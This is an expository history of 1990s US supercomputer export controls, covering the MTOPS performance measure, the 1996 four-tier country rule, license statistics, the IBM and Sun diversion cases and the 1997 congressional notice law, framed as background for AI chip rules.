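# Country tiers in 1990s US supercomputer export controls, and what their obsolescence predicts for AI chip rules

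## Computer export controls before 1996 and the MTOPS measure

Computer export controls limit which computers a country's companies may sell abroad and to whom. The United States has had such controls since the 1940s. In the 1990s they relied on a performance threshold, a calculated speed above which a sale needed the government's permission, and a ranking of foreign countries by the risk of selling to them. In January 1996 the government sorted every country into one of four tiers, with limits that varied by tier. Ordinary computers kept reaching those limits, so the government raised them repeatedly, and in 2006 it stopped using the unit they were measured in. Since 2022 it has used a performance threshold to control exports of chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and a January 2025 rule, which it never enforced, put countries into three tiers for those chips. The older rules lasted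 long enough to show how well performance thresholds and country tiers work over time.

An export license is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular buyer. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, explains that the Export Administration Act lets the Commerce Department require a license for goods that raise a national security or foreign policy concern, and that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy help review the applications. In the early 1990s the regulations called this permission a "validated license". A "general license" was a standing permission that any exporter could use without applying, if the goods and the destination met its terms.

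Fast computers are dual-use goods, with both civil and military uses. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that the executive branch identified four areas of defense use: nuclear weapons, cryptology (making and breaking codes), conventional weapons and military operations. The work on conventional weapons is mostly engineering. Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998) recounts that American designers used fast computers for stealth aircraft, rocket motors and acoustic detectors for shallow water.

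The nuclear case is the oldest and the least straightforward. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a briefing for Congress, notes that the designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules. Simulating an explosion requires data from real ones, which few countries have. For a country with such data, a fast computer reduces the number of further tests it needs and helps it hide the work. So the machines matter most to states that already have the bomb and want a smaller or better one. *High Performance Computers* (1999), by the House Select Committee that investigated China's acquisition of American technology, similarly concludes that designing a warhead does not require such a computer, though one of moderate speed is useful.

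### CoCom and the arrangement with Japan

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies controlled computer exports through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began in 1949 and met in Paris. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Multilateral Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) described its members as the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia, and its targets as the Soviet Union, the former Warsaw Pact states, China and several others. The members kept a common list of controlled goods, consulted often, and could block one another's exports.

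Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer bound for a communist country needed approval. This first became unworkable for personal computers, which manufacturers in many countries were making by the million. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted the requirement for the first of them, including the IBM PC-XT. CoCom cut its whole control list by a third in June 1990 and by half in May 1991. Fitzwater said the spread of the technology had ended controls on most of the computers the United States then exported. CoCom closed in March 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to control.

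Controls on supercomputers held up much better. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, found few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War. Much of this was due to the machines themselves, which were large and few and needed the maker's engineers to keep them running.

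In the early 1980s Japanese firms began to build supercomputers that competed with American ones, so American controls alone could no longer keep such machines from anyone. The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to regulate these exports jointly, including sales to non-communist countries, which CoCom did not cover. For seven years the arrangement had no published rules. The two governments kept a joint list of the ten or so fastest machines and added new ones that exceeded 100 megaflops (100 million floating-point operations per second). Commerce officials agreed on the conditions of each sale, called safeguards, with the manufacturer. These could include round-the-clock surveillance of the computer, audits of its activity records and limits on who could enter the room. American manufacturers found the decisions arbitrary and complained that Japan held its own firms to a looser standard.

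### From 195 to 1,500 MTOPS

In 1988 Congress required a public definition of a supercomputer. That December the Commerce Department proposed a threshold of 160 megaflops, the peak speed of the Cray-1, a 1970s machine. In January 1990 it proposed thresholds of 100, 150 and 300 megaflops for different groups of countries. Neither proposal became a final rule.

The definition that took effect came from talks with Japan in June 1991. Fitzwater (1991), in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*, announced it as 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a new unit that CoCom had adopted the year before. The United States and Japan would consult each other before selling such a machine to a country of concern, such as one that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Commerce Department published the definition in February 1992 and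 in May added five levels of safeguards, a ranking of countries that predates the 1996 tiers. Japan, as the other supplier, faced no safeguards. Britain and France faced minimal ones, South Korea and Sweden had to supply a safeguards plan, a further group also needed a certificate from the importing government, and a country such as Iran could expect a refusal.

Ordinary products reached the 195 MTOPS line after about a year. The law now treated makers of workstations, the powerful desktop machines used by engineers and film studios, as supercomputer companies. On Bill Clinton's first visit to Silicon Valley after his election, a Silicon Graphics employee asked him to lift the limits because her company was building workstations above them. The limit for exporting without a license was even further behind the market. In September 1993 it was 12.5 MTOPS, roughly the speed of a 33-megahertz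 Intel 486 processor, which a hobbyist could buy for about $1,000, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). That month the administration announced that it would raise this lower limit to 194 MTOPS at once, ask CoCom to raise it to 500, and raise the threshold that defined a supercomputer to 2,000. Industry lobbyists had asked for the 194 and 2,000 figures.

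Japan did not accept 2,000, and because the control was joint, the threshold could rise only as fast as the more reluctant government allowed. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Japan protested that the United States had decided unilaterally, and then would agree only to 1,500. The two governments settled on 1,500 in December 1993. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) made that number American law on February 24, 1994, and noted that the United States was still seeking 2,000. (The bureau, the Commerce Department office that wrote these rules, has been the Bureau of Industry and Security since 2002.) Some later histories, including Johnston's, give 2,000 as the 1993 definition, but that was the announced figure, not the one in the regulation. When the threshold came up again in 1995, according to Odessey's *Relaxation of Export Controls on Computers Will Go Ahead* (1995),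 officials from the competing American industry accused Japan of stalling to protect its manufacturers from stronger competitors.

The 1994 rule also set several limits that varied with the buyer. Computers of up to 260 MTOPS could go to most of the world under a general license. Above that, eligible countries on a nuclear nonproliferation list could receive computers of up to 500 MTOPS without an individual license, and other eligible countries could receive computers of up to 1,000 MTOPS. China, Iran and Syria were not eligible for either of the higher limits.

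### How to calculate composite theoretical performance

All of these limits depend on a figure called composite theoretical performance, or CTP, which an exporter works out from a computer's design without running it. CTP replaced an older measure, the processing data rate, which had failed for parallel machines. Lawrence (1989), in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, showed the problem with two examples from the rules for China. An exporter could have shipped a system of sixteen linked processors, each with its own memory, because the rules rated each processor separately. A weaker system, with two of the same processors sharing one large memory, exceeded the limits.

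CTP has three steps. The basic unit is the "computing element", typically a circuit that does arithmetic.

The first step gives each element a rate, R, in millions of operations per second. For floating-point arithmetic, R is 1 divided by the time in microseconds of an addition or a multiplication, whichever is faster. For fixed-point (whole-number) arithmetic, R is 1 divided by three times the time of an addition. If an element can start a new operation on every clock tick, the time used is one tick. A circuit that performs an addition and a multiplication in the same tick counts as two elements.

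The second step adjusts for word length, the number of bits in each number the element handles. The exporter multiplies R by L = 1/3 + (word length)/96 to get the element's theoretical performance, TP. L is 1 at 64 bits, 2/3 at 32 bits, and 1/2 at 16 bits. If an element handles several word lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TP.

The third step adds the elements together, from fastest to slowest, with a discount on every element after the first:

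CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

Every coefficient C is 0.75 for elements that share a memory. For elements with separate memories, the coefficients fall as the number of elements grows. The formula and its coefficients were still in force in the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001).

A hypothetical processor has a 100 megahertz clock, so each tick lasts 0.01 microseconds. Its floating-point circuit starts one 64-bit addition or multiplication per tick. R is 1/0.01 = 100, L is 1, and with a single element the CTP is 100 MTOPS. If the processor can add and multiply in the same tick, it has two elements sharing a memory, and the CTP rises to 100 + 0.75 × 100 = 175 MTOPS. A separate whole-number circuit that adds 32-bit numbers at the same time has an R of 1/(3 × 0.01) = 33.3 and a TP of 33.3 × 2/3 = 22.2, so it contributes another 0.75 × 22.2 = 16.7 MTOPS. The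 total is 191.7 MTOPS, just under the 1992 supercomputer threshold, which the same chip would have exceeded with a 102 megahertz clock.

In a multiprocessor built from the simplest version of that chip, rated at 100 MTOPS, nineteen processors sharing a memory total 100 + 18 × 75 = 1,450 MTOPS. A twentieth raises the total to 1,525, which made the machine a supercomputer under the 1994 rule. If instead each of 512 processors has its own memory and a fast link to the rest, the total is calculated as follows.

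| Processors, in order | Coefficient | MTOPS added |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 100 |
| 2nd to 32nd | 0.75 | 2,325 |
| 33rd to 64th | 0.60 | 1,920 |
| 65th to 256th | 0.45 | 8,640 |
| 257th to 512th | 0.30 | 7,680 |
| Total | | 20,665 |

That is about 40 percent of the sum of the 512 chips' ratings. A "fast link" means at least 20 megabytes per second. With slower links, the coefficients shrink in proportion, except that the second to twelfth processors keep the full 0.75 if each is rated above 50 MTOPS. At 10 megabytes per second, the total is 10,795.

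Manufacturers still use the formula because some countries require the figure. Intel lists its 64-core Xeon Phi 7210, which runs at 1,300 megahertz, at 2,669,333 MTOPS. The formula gives exactly this number if each core performs 32 additions and 32 multiplications on 32-bit numbers per tick. That makes 128 elements, each with a TP of 32 × 1,300 × 2/3, and a combined factor of 1 + 127 × 0.75. Intel rates the Celeron N4020, an entry-level laptop chip, at 11,183 MTOPS, more than seven times the supercomputer threshold of 1994.

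A company can calculate CTP for any machine from the design alone, but the measure leaves out most of what determines how fast a real program runs. Memory speed has little effect, because the timings assume, wherever the design allows, that the numbers are already in the processor's registers, and they use the shortest time the manufacturer certifies. The speed of links between processors counts only up to 20 megabytes per second, and CTP does not include message delays or software. While the measure was still a proposal, the computer designer Bell objected in *If you like pointless exercises* that no machine could ever reach its CTP. The government conceded some of the measure's faults much later, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

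The exclusion that turned out to matter most forbids adding together the ratings of computers connected by a local network. Sixty-four of the hypothetical chips rate 4,345 MTOPS when built into one machine with fast links, but if each chip is in its own box and the boxes are joined with office cabling, they count as sixty-four separate computers of 100 MTOPS each.

### Foreign availability and controllability

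A formula can rank computers without determining which ones a government should control. Officials and their advisers justified thresholds with two ideas.

Foreign availability means that a restricted country can buy comparable goods, in quantity, from suppliers outside the control. The control then loses the exporter a sale without keeping such goods from the buyer. In May 1991, CoCom members agreed to decontrol goods that were widely available outside their own countries. Johnston reports that they judged the most powerful computers available there to perform at 26 MTOPS. A joint study by the American and Russian academies of sciences that year found that Russian industry could not yet make the equivalent of a 386, the processor then in most American desktop computers. This evidence supported decontrolling small machines but gave very little reason to decontrol large ones. Even so, the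 American license-free limit in 1993 was 12.5 MTOPS, less than half the level that CoCom had found on sale elsewhere two years earlier. By then manufacturers were also pointing to Taiwanese and Korean rivals outside CoCom, a complaint that served their own interests but was not implausible.

Controllability concerns whether anyone can police where a country's own products go. A computer that only American firms make may still be uncontrollable if they sell hundreds of thousands of them through dealers on every continent. According to Goodman and colleagues, controllability depends on a machine's power and size, how easily its owner can expand it, how many units exist, how many firms make it, how many channels they sell it through, and how quickly new models replace old ones. An early Cray was controllable on nearly all of these counts, while a workstation was controllable on hardly any.

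*Building on the Basics* estimated the performance level below which no realistic effort by government and industry could stop computers from spreading, allowing up to two years after a product's launch for its market to mature. It put that level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, and projected that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The threshold then in force, less than a year and a half old, was 1,500 MTOPS. The report recommended that the government recalculate the level at least every twelve months, and observed that the government had tended to put off reviews until enough pressure built up from industry.

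## The four-tier rule of January 1996

*Building on the Basics* came out of a review that the government had already begun. In early 1995 an interagency group under the National Security Council asked for a study of the controls, in time for talks with Japan later that year. Goodman and colleagues had about three months, from late April to late July, and warned that some errors would remain. President Clinton announced new computer controls on October 6, 1995, a month before the study's publication date, and the Commerce Department put them into force on January 22, 1996. Officials later told GAO they had relied on four sources, but they consistently cited only this study.

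### The range for a workable threshold

Goodman and colleagues argued that controls on fast computers can work only if three conditions hold: there are important military problems that nobody can solve well without such computers, there are hostile countries with the skill to tackle those problems, and the computers are of a kind that a government can track. If all three hold, there should be a range of performance within which a threshold does some good, and they spent most of the study trying to find the upper and lower limits of that range.

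The lower bound is the performance that a hostile country can get despite the controls, either by building its own machines or by buying Western ones that nobody can track. Russia, China and India had all built parallel computers, increasingly from Western chips, and some of these had once outperformed every untrackable Western machine. By 1995 none did, because workstation makers had begun to put many processors into one cabinet, and the performance of such machines had risen about a hundredfold in three years.

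Silicon Graphics' Challenge series and the Cray CS6400 set the bound in 1995. One Silicon Graphics model cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. Customers could buy a small configuration below the threshold and add processor boards later without calling the manufacturer. Both companies were confident that they knew where nearly all of their cabinets were, but they could not know how many processors each one held.

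The lower bound was roughly 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. The jump in 1997 required little guesswork because, with two years allowed for a market to mature, the machines behind that figure were already on their way to customers in 1995. The authors conceded that two years might be too long, since manufacturers often make 70 to 90 percent of a workstation's lifetime sales in that time. They also gave clusters little weight, because a cluster could match a single machine of the same nominal power only on some problems.

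The upper bound depends on what military users need. Every application requires some minimum computing power to give a useful answer in a useful time. Goodman and colleagues drew these minimums as stalactites hanging down toward the rising performance level of uncontrollable computers. Once that level reaches an application's minimum, controls can no longer keep the application from anyone. To find the minimums, the researchers asked engineers for the smallest computer on which they could do their work and looked up its MTOPS rating. They also used less precise Defense Department data on about 700 applications.

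A large share of the research and testing applications needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, so the controls could no longer prevent them. Goodman and colleagues concluded that codebreaking and basic nuclear weapon design, the traditional reasons for the controls, no longer justified them. The applications still out of reach fell into two groups. The first began at about 7,000 MTOPS and consisted mostly of research and development, such as designing acoustic sensors and processing radar images. The second began at about 10,000 MTOPS and consisted mostly of military operations, such as battlefield surveillance, defense against anti-ship missiles and weather forecasts precise enough for commanders to use. It also included simulating nuclear blasts, for a country that had test data, so there was still some nuclear justification for controls. A threshold above a group would release the computers needed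 for everything in that group, so it made sense to set a threshold just below a group.

Controls lose their purpose if the lower bound rises until uncontrollable computers can run every important application, and they become impossible to enforce if it reaches the performance of the fastest machines on sale. In June 1995, at least 250 of the 500 most powerful computers on a public list were still above the bound. But the authors described how this gap could close if manufacturers stopped building powerful machines from proprietary technology and turned to ordinary components that anyone could buy and combine. They expected the controls to remain workable for about two years and then weaken. Their follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), tested the same three conditions and found the controls still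 viable but much weaker. By then it was hard to find an application that clearly met all three.

The 1995 study ended with four options for the new threshold:

- **4,200 to 5,000 MTOPS** would control everything that could be controlled, but would soon be out of date.
- **5,000 to 7,000** would give up very few further applications and would last through 1996.
- **7,000 to 10,000** had little to recommend it, because it would release the sensor and radar applications.
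- **10,000 to 15,000** would release military weather forecasting, surveillance drones and nuclear blast simulation as well, a large cost that the authors thought unnecessary for the time being.

### From forecasts to thresholds

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), the text of the new rule, summarizes this analysis in two judgments: that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would become widely available on open international markets within two years, and that computers of 10,000 MTOPS and above had a significant number of strategic applications.

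The rule made each number an export limit. Civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China could receive computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license, because they would soon be able to get such machines anyway. Buyers in less worrying countries, such as South Korea and Poland, could receive computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS, the level at which strategic uses became numerous.

The limit of 7,000 is the top of the study's second option. The limit of 10,000 is harder to reconcile with the study, which had advised against releasing the applications between 7,000 and 10,000. But Goodman and colleagues were choosing a single threshold, and they thought the number of countries under control mattered much less than whether the controls should exist at all. The government had announced that it wanted to match its controls to the risk of each destination, and it released machines in that range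 only to countries it trusted more. So the government took the numbers from the study but came up with the four tiers itself.

The rule also set a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers in the group that included Russia and China. This was less than half the level the study called uncontrollable, and officials could not tell GAO how they had chosen it. It may have come from the supercomputer threshold that Japan rejected in 1993, which was also 2,000 MTOPS. The best argument for such a low limit is that it alerted the government to risky sales, even if the buyer could have found a similar machine elsewhere. Goodman and colleagues had mentioned this use for a low threshold, but not for one this low.

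None of these limits could last. The administration wanted a policy that would remain effective for 18 to 24 months. The study projected that uncontrollable computers would exceed the 7,000 limit in 1997 and the 10,000 limit before the end of the decade. The rule set no date for raising either limit.

### Limits and conditions in the four tiers

The Bureau of Export Administration deleted the word "supercomputer" from its regulations and assigned every country to a computer tier. Exporters could ship computers of up to 2,000 MTOPS to countries in the first three tiers under an existing general license. The bureau created a new license for faster machines, General License G-CTP, with a ceiling that depended on the tier. Exporters had to apply for an individual license to ship computers above the ceiling.

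| Tier | Example countries | Individual license needed | Licensing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Australia, Turkey, Mexico | Never | No application needed |
| 2 | South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Poland, Hungary, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS | Generally approve |
| 3 | Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Saudi Arabia | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers or uses; above 7,000 for everyone | Case by case for military and weapons-related sales; generally approve others |
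| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | From 6 MTOPS for Sudan and Syria; any computer for the rest, with minor exceptions | Generally deny |

A British buyer could now receive the fastest computer in the world without a license, while the limit for Syria was about half the rating of the hobbyist's 486 processor of 1993. The policy for tier 4 was mostly the old one, with Sudan added. The larger changes were in tiers 1 and 2. Sweden and South Korea had faced the same safeguards in 1992, but now Sweden had no limit and South Korea had a limit of 10,000.

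The bureau listed 36 safeguards that it could require for sales that still needed a license. Some were very intrusive. Security staff, with guidance from the exporter, could inspect any program, or stop one that was already running and examine its output. An independent consultant could audit the site every quarter at the owner's expense. A university might have to set up a panel to review every request to use the machine. Banks, insurers and operators of reservation systems could usually expect a shorter list. These safeguards came only with individual licenses, so raising a limit also ended surveillance of new machines below it.

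Nationals of tier 4 countries could not use a computer shipped under G-CTP, in person or over a network, even in a tier 1 country. A German university that bought a 3,000 MTOPS machine, for example, could not give an Iranian student an account on it. Commercial users such as banks only had to prevent these nationals from programming the machine, so an Iranian with a German bank account could presumably still use it. The owner also needed authorization to resell the computer abroad.

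The bureau extended the 7,000 MTOPS limit to some foreign-built computers. A foreign manufacturer needed American approval to sell a machine above that limit to a tier 3 or tier 4 country if the machine contained controlled American processors or high-speed interconnects. Most of the world's leading microprocessors were American designs, so the rule covered much of the foreign competition.

### Two limits for tier 3

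The administration wanted to make civilian sales to tier 3 easier while keeping computers from armed forces and weapons programs in the same countries. The rule therefore set a lower limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, for anyone working on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and for any other buyer who planned to use the computer for such work. The 7,000 MTOPS limit applied to everyone.

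The Bureau of Export Administration gave the example of a 5,000 MTOPS graphics workstation, which needed no license if it was going to a civilian customer in India but did if it was going to an Indian missile laboratory. An 8,000 MTOPS machine needed a license whoever the customer was, although the bureau would generally approve a civilian sale. For a military or weapons-related sale, officials would consider the roles of the buyer and the importing country in weapons work, that country's relations with other governments of concern, and whether the computer would serve one purpose or several.

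Between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, the need for a license depended entirely on the customer, and the exporter had to decide what kind of customer it had. Government reviewers had previously made this judgment, sometimes using information that no company could see. The Commerce Department published a list of warning signs and encouraged companies to call when in doubt so that officials could look into the buyer. Even so, some officials and industry representatives told GAO that companies did not know enough to distinguish civilian from military customers in some tier 3 countries, especially China. Exporters also had an incentive to judge a customer to be civilian, because they could then make the sale immediately.

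One sentence of the rule withholds the general license from all military and weapons-related buyers in tier 3, but the next forbids sales under that license to "known" military users and weapons programs. An exporter could reasonably wonder which standard applied if a customer had lied.

Exporters also had to keep records of every computer of 2,000 MTOPS or more that they sold abroad, including to tier 1. The records had to show the date, the number of machines and their ratings, the value, the intended use, and the names and addresses of the final user and every intermediary. The bureau estimated that recordkeeping would take two minutes per transaction. It also planned to require reports every six months on sales to certain destinations, once CoCom's successor was operating. The records served another of the President's stated goals, to track sales worldwide and learn how high-speed computers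 might contribute to military work. For most sales, they replaced the license application as the government's source of information about the buyer.

### How the government sorted countries

According to GAO, officials assigned countries to tiers by six criteria:

1. evidence of weapons programs or other activities that threatened national security or regional stability
2. membership in agreements on nonproliferation and export control
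3. the quality of the country's own export controls, and the risk that goods would be diverted
4. overall relations with the United States
5. United Nations sanctions
6. the history of earlier license applications

None of these criteria measures what a country could do with a computer of a given speed, an omission that GAO criticized. The rule also did not explain why any particular country was placed in its tier under the criteria, so the reasons for the odder placements are partly guesswork.

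Mexico was the only Latin American country in tier 1, apparently because the President had promised to free computer exports within North America. Canada appears in the bureau's description of tier 1 but not in the list itself, probably because exports to Canada rarely needed a license.

Israel was in tier 3, with the same limits as China, despite its close relations with the United States. The most likely reason is the criterion on nonproliferation agreements, because Israel, like India and Pakistan, had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had all joined the treaty, so this criterion cannot explain why the bureau put them in tier 3 with the rest of the former Soviet Union. It put Poland, Hungary, Slovenia, the Czech Republic and Slovakia in tier 2.

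Tier 2 also covered most of Africa and much of Asia, including Burma, Liberia, Somalia and Zaire. Other restrictions aside, an exporter could send a 9,000 MTOPS computer to Somalia without a license but needed one to send it to Estonia. Few people in Somalia were looking to buy such a machine, so the practical risk was small. These placements suggest that officials spent most of their effort on the countries they were worried about and put much of the rest of the world in tier 2.

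The tiers of some small states are harder to explain. Monaco, San Marino and Liechtenstein were in tier 1, but Andorra, which lies between two tier 1 countries, was in tier 3. So was Vanuatu, although most of the Pacific islands were in tier 2. Perhaps officials thought that goods might pass through these two countries to others. The listing of Laos was plainly a mistake. The rule prints the country lists twice, and both times Laos appears in tier 2 and tier 3, so a 9,000 MTOPS computer for a buyer in Vientiane needed a license under the tier 3 listing but not under the tier 2 one.

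The slip over Laos was easy to correct, but the breadth of tier 3 was part of the design. The same two limits applied to all 49 entries, from Russia and China, with their large nuclear arsenals, to Andorra and Vanuatu. Raising the tier's limits to suit the Baltic states would have raised them for China too, so the government could treat one country differently only by moving it to another tier.

### The fall in license numbers

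GAO found that the number of licenses fell sharply between fiscal year 1995, the last full year under the old limits, and fiscal year 1997, the first full year under the new ones.

| Fiscal year | Applications | Approved | Denied | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 459 | 395 | 1 | 63 |
| 1997 | 125 | 42 | 6 | 77 |

Approvals fell by 89 percent between 1995 and 1997. The 1995 figures support the industry's complaint that the old system was mostly paperwork, since officials refused only one of the 396 applications they decided. In 1997 they refused six of 48. An increase in the refusal rate is roughly what one would expect if the rule had removed the routine cases and left the doubtful ones, though six refusals are too few to prove much. GAO did not explain why more than half of the 1997 applications were withdrawn. It also cautioned that the rule might not account for all of the changes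 in licensed and unlicensed exports.

Exports of high-performance computers to every tier increased between January 1996 and September 1997, so weaker sales did not cause the decline. Tier 1 received 72 percent of the machines. Almost 96 percent of exports over about two years needed no individual license. About 85 percent of the machines were rated between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, well below the limits of 7,000 and 10,000 that had taken much analysis to set. In tier 3, the exporter's opinion of the customer decided whether the government would review the sale of a machine of that size.

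## Unlicensed shipments, Congress and the first audits, 1997–1998

Two sales soon showed the risk of letting exporters decide which customers were civilian. In 1996 IBM's subsidiary in Moscow sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and in February 1997 a server made by Sun Microsystems left the United States for a military institute in China. The 1996 rule required a license for both sales, but neither seller had one. In November 1997 Congress took back part of the discretion the rule had given exporters.

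### The IBM computers at Sarov

The Soviet Union designed its hydrogen bomb in Sarov, a town also known by its Soviet name, Arzamas-16. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the US government had refused several times to let Russia have American computers for nuclear work. According to Miller (1998), who covered the court case for the Washington Post, IBM's Moscow subsidiary sold the laboratory in Sarov 17 high-performance computers anyway and told IBM's headquarters that they were for oil field research. A Russian employee of IBM later installed at least 16 of them at the laboratory.

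The subsidiary pleaded guilty on July 31, 1998, admitting that it had reason to believe the laboratory would use the machines to design, build or test nuclear weapons. Prosecutors had no evidence that IBM's American executives knew of the shipments, according to Physics Today (1998). The court imposed the maximum fine of $8.5 million, or $500,000 for each of 17 counts. The Commerce Department also banned the subsidiary from exporting for two years but suspended the ban. In return, the subsidiary agreed to avoid nuclear and military customers for those two years and to stop using certain license exceptions for fast computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Enters Guilty Plea to Unlawful Export of Computers* (1998).

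Russia openly acknowledged the purchase. Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* notes that the minister of atomic energy, Victor Mikhailov, said in January 1997 that the computers would help keep Russia's nuclear weapons safe and reliable. Ministry officials insisted they had been promised such computers if Russia signed the treaty banning nuclear tests. IBM tried to recall the machines, but the reseller refused to cooperate, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The Russian government then declined to help with an American inquiry.

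The US government at first insisted that the computers be returned. After two years of talks, it accepted a compromise, and 16 of them moved to a new civilian computing center that opened in October 1999. The center was in Sarov, where the computers already were.

### The Sun server at Changsha

The Chinese case involved one Sun E5000 server of about 2,700 MTOPS. Exporting it to China required a license if the buyer was military but not if the buyer was civilian. The buyer was the National University of Defense Technology, a military school in Changsha that taught courses on missile and rocket research. It also went by the name Changsha Institute of Science and Technology.

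The server reached Changsha through Hong Kong, which was in tier 2 and could import machines of up to 10,000 MTOPS without a license. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Is China Diverting High Technology to US Foes?* that a Hong Kong firm bought the server and resold it to a scientific institute near Beijing. The Bureau of Export Administration later charged that Sun's Hong Kong subsidiaries and others had conspired to hide the real customer. In March 1997, when the bureau was already investigating, it received a statement that the server's purpose was "city electricity".

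Reinsch told the New York Times that the case showed "the system works", because existing safeguards had detected the diversion. *Guess Who's Misusing a Computer?*, a hostile opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, replied that officials had found the server only because congressional committees asked them to look. In June 1997 the government concluded that the server was in Changsha, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright complained to China's foreign minister. China maintained that the purchase was legal but agreed in September to return the server, which arrived in the United States in November.

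The penalties came six years later, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003) announced that Sun would pay $269,000 to settle 24 charges, which also covered an unlicensed sale of two servers to the Egyptian Army. Two Hong Kong subsidiaries agreed to pay $11,000 each, then the maximum for one violation, and the Hong Kong reseller agreed to $22,000.

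Reinsch gave his main defense of the 1996 rule at a September 1998 Senate hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). He called the Russian sale an outright violation of the rules and denied that they had a gap that allowed it. That is fair, since the sellers in both cases needed licenses under the rule as it stood. But before 1996, a sale of this size to Russia, China or Hong Kong would have needed a license whoever the customer was. A dishonest seller could still have lied on the application, but officials would have had a chance to check it against their own intelligence before the machine left the country.

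### The law of November 1997

Congress's remedy was in sections 1211 to 1215 of the annual defense authorization act, which became law on November 18, 1997. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reprints them with their later amendments. They left the 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian sales to tier 3 in place and added a procedure for everything above 2,000 MTOPS:

1. The exporter notifies the Commerce Department of the planned sale.
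2. Within 24 hours, Commerce passes the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.
3. Any of the five agencies may object in writing within ten days of the notification.
4. If one objects, the exporter needs an individual license. If none does, the exporter may ship.

The exporter still gave its opinion of the customer, but now five agencies could check it first.

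The President could raise the 2,000 MTOPS level only after sending Congress a report on whether computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries, what military uses they could have, and how those uses would affect American security. The new level would take effect 180 days later, a wait that Congress later shortened to 60 days. At the rate Goodman and colleagues had projected for 1996 to 1997, the performance of uncontrollable computers would rise by about a quarter during the original 180-day wait.

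Congress also restricted changes to tier 3. The President could add a country at any time, but removing one required a report and a 120-day wait, and five countries could not be removed at all. Russia and China had to stay because they were recognized nuclear-weapon states outside NATO. India, Pakistan and Israel had to stay because they had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the test-ban treaty could not take effect without their ratification. In 1996 officials had assigned countries to tiers at their own discretion, but now only Congress could release these five from the notice requirement.

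The Commerce Department had to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to tier 3 countries after the law passed. The law set no deadline for visits, but each year the department had to explain to Congress why it had not visited each computer it missed. At first, the threshold for visits would have stayed at 2,000 MTOPS even if the President raised the threshold for notices. Congress linked the two thresholds in October 1999.

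The notice procedure began in February 1998. By September the agencies were objecting to about 15 or 16 percent of notices, according to Reinsch. In fiscal 1995, by comparison, officials had refused one license application out of 396. An objection turned the notice into a license application, and Commerce returned most of these without a decision because they contained too little information. Many of the companies never reapplied. Reinsch did not know whether they had lost the sale, found the process too much trouble or expected a refusal. Johnson, the GAO official who testified at the same hearing, said that companies had reported no lost sales because of the new procedure, which seems slightly inconsistent with Reinsch's account.

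### Visits to computers in China

Post-shipment verification, the practice of checking on a computer after delivery, was much older than the law, but officials had used it sparingly. GAO counted 20 visits to computers by embassy staff over three years, and 19 by special teams from Washington in 1997. In the ten months after the law passed, Commerce made about 66 visits in tier 3 countries. All but one were satisfactory, and the exception was not in China.

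Reinsch valued the visits but objected to having to make all of them. His enforcement staff wanted to concentrate on doubtful buyers, but the law also required them to visit sites where a trusted manufacturer's engineer had made a repair two weeks earlier. He put the cost of a six-week trip with 20 visits at $30,000 to $40,000, or $1,500 to $2,000 a visit. At that price, checking all 171 fast computers that tier 3 countries received in fiscal 1997 would have cost at most about $340,000, so money was probably a smaller obstacle than staff time and access.

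Visits also established less than Congress may have hoped. Inspectors could confirm that a computer was where it should be, but scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that an owner could easily hide how it was being used. Experts would have to examine the machine's internal records to find out, and most inspectors were embassy staff with no training in computers. Reinsch replied that inspectors learned much more than the machine's location, and that about 55 of them would be trained the next day.

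China had allowed no such visits before June 1998, when it reached an agreement with the United States during President Clinton's trip to Beijing. The agreement covered all kinds of goods. American officials had to ask permission, each side had a fixed period in which to act, and Chinese officials accompanied the inspectors. This ruled out surprise inspections, though Reinsch pointed out that the United States would impose the same condition on foreign inspectors. Britain, Germany and France did not admit American inspectors, but made the checks themselves and shared the results.

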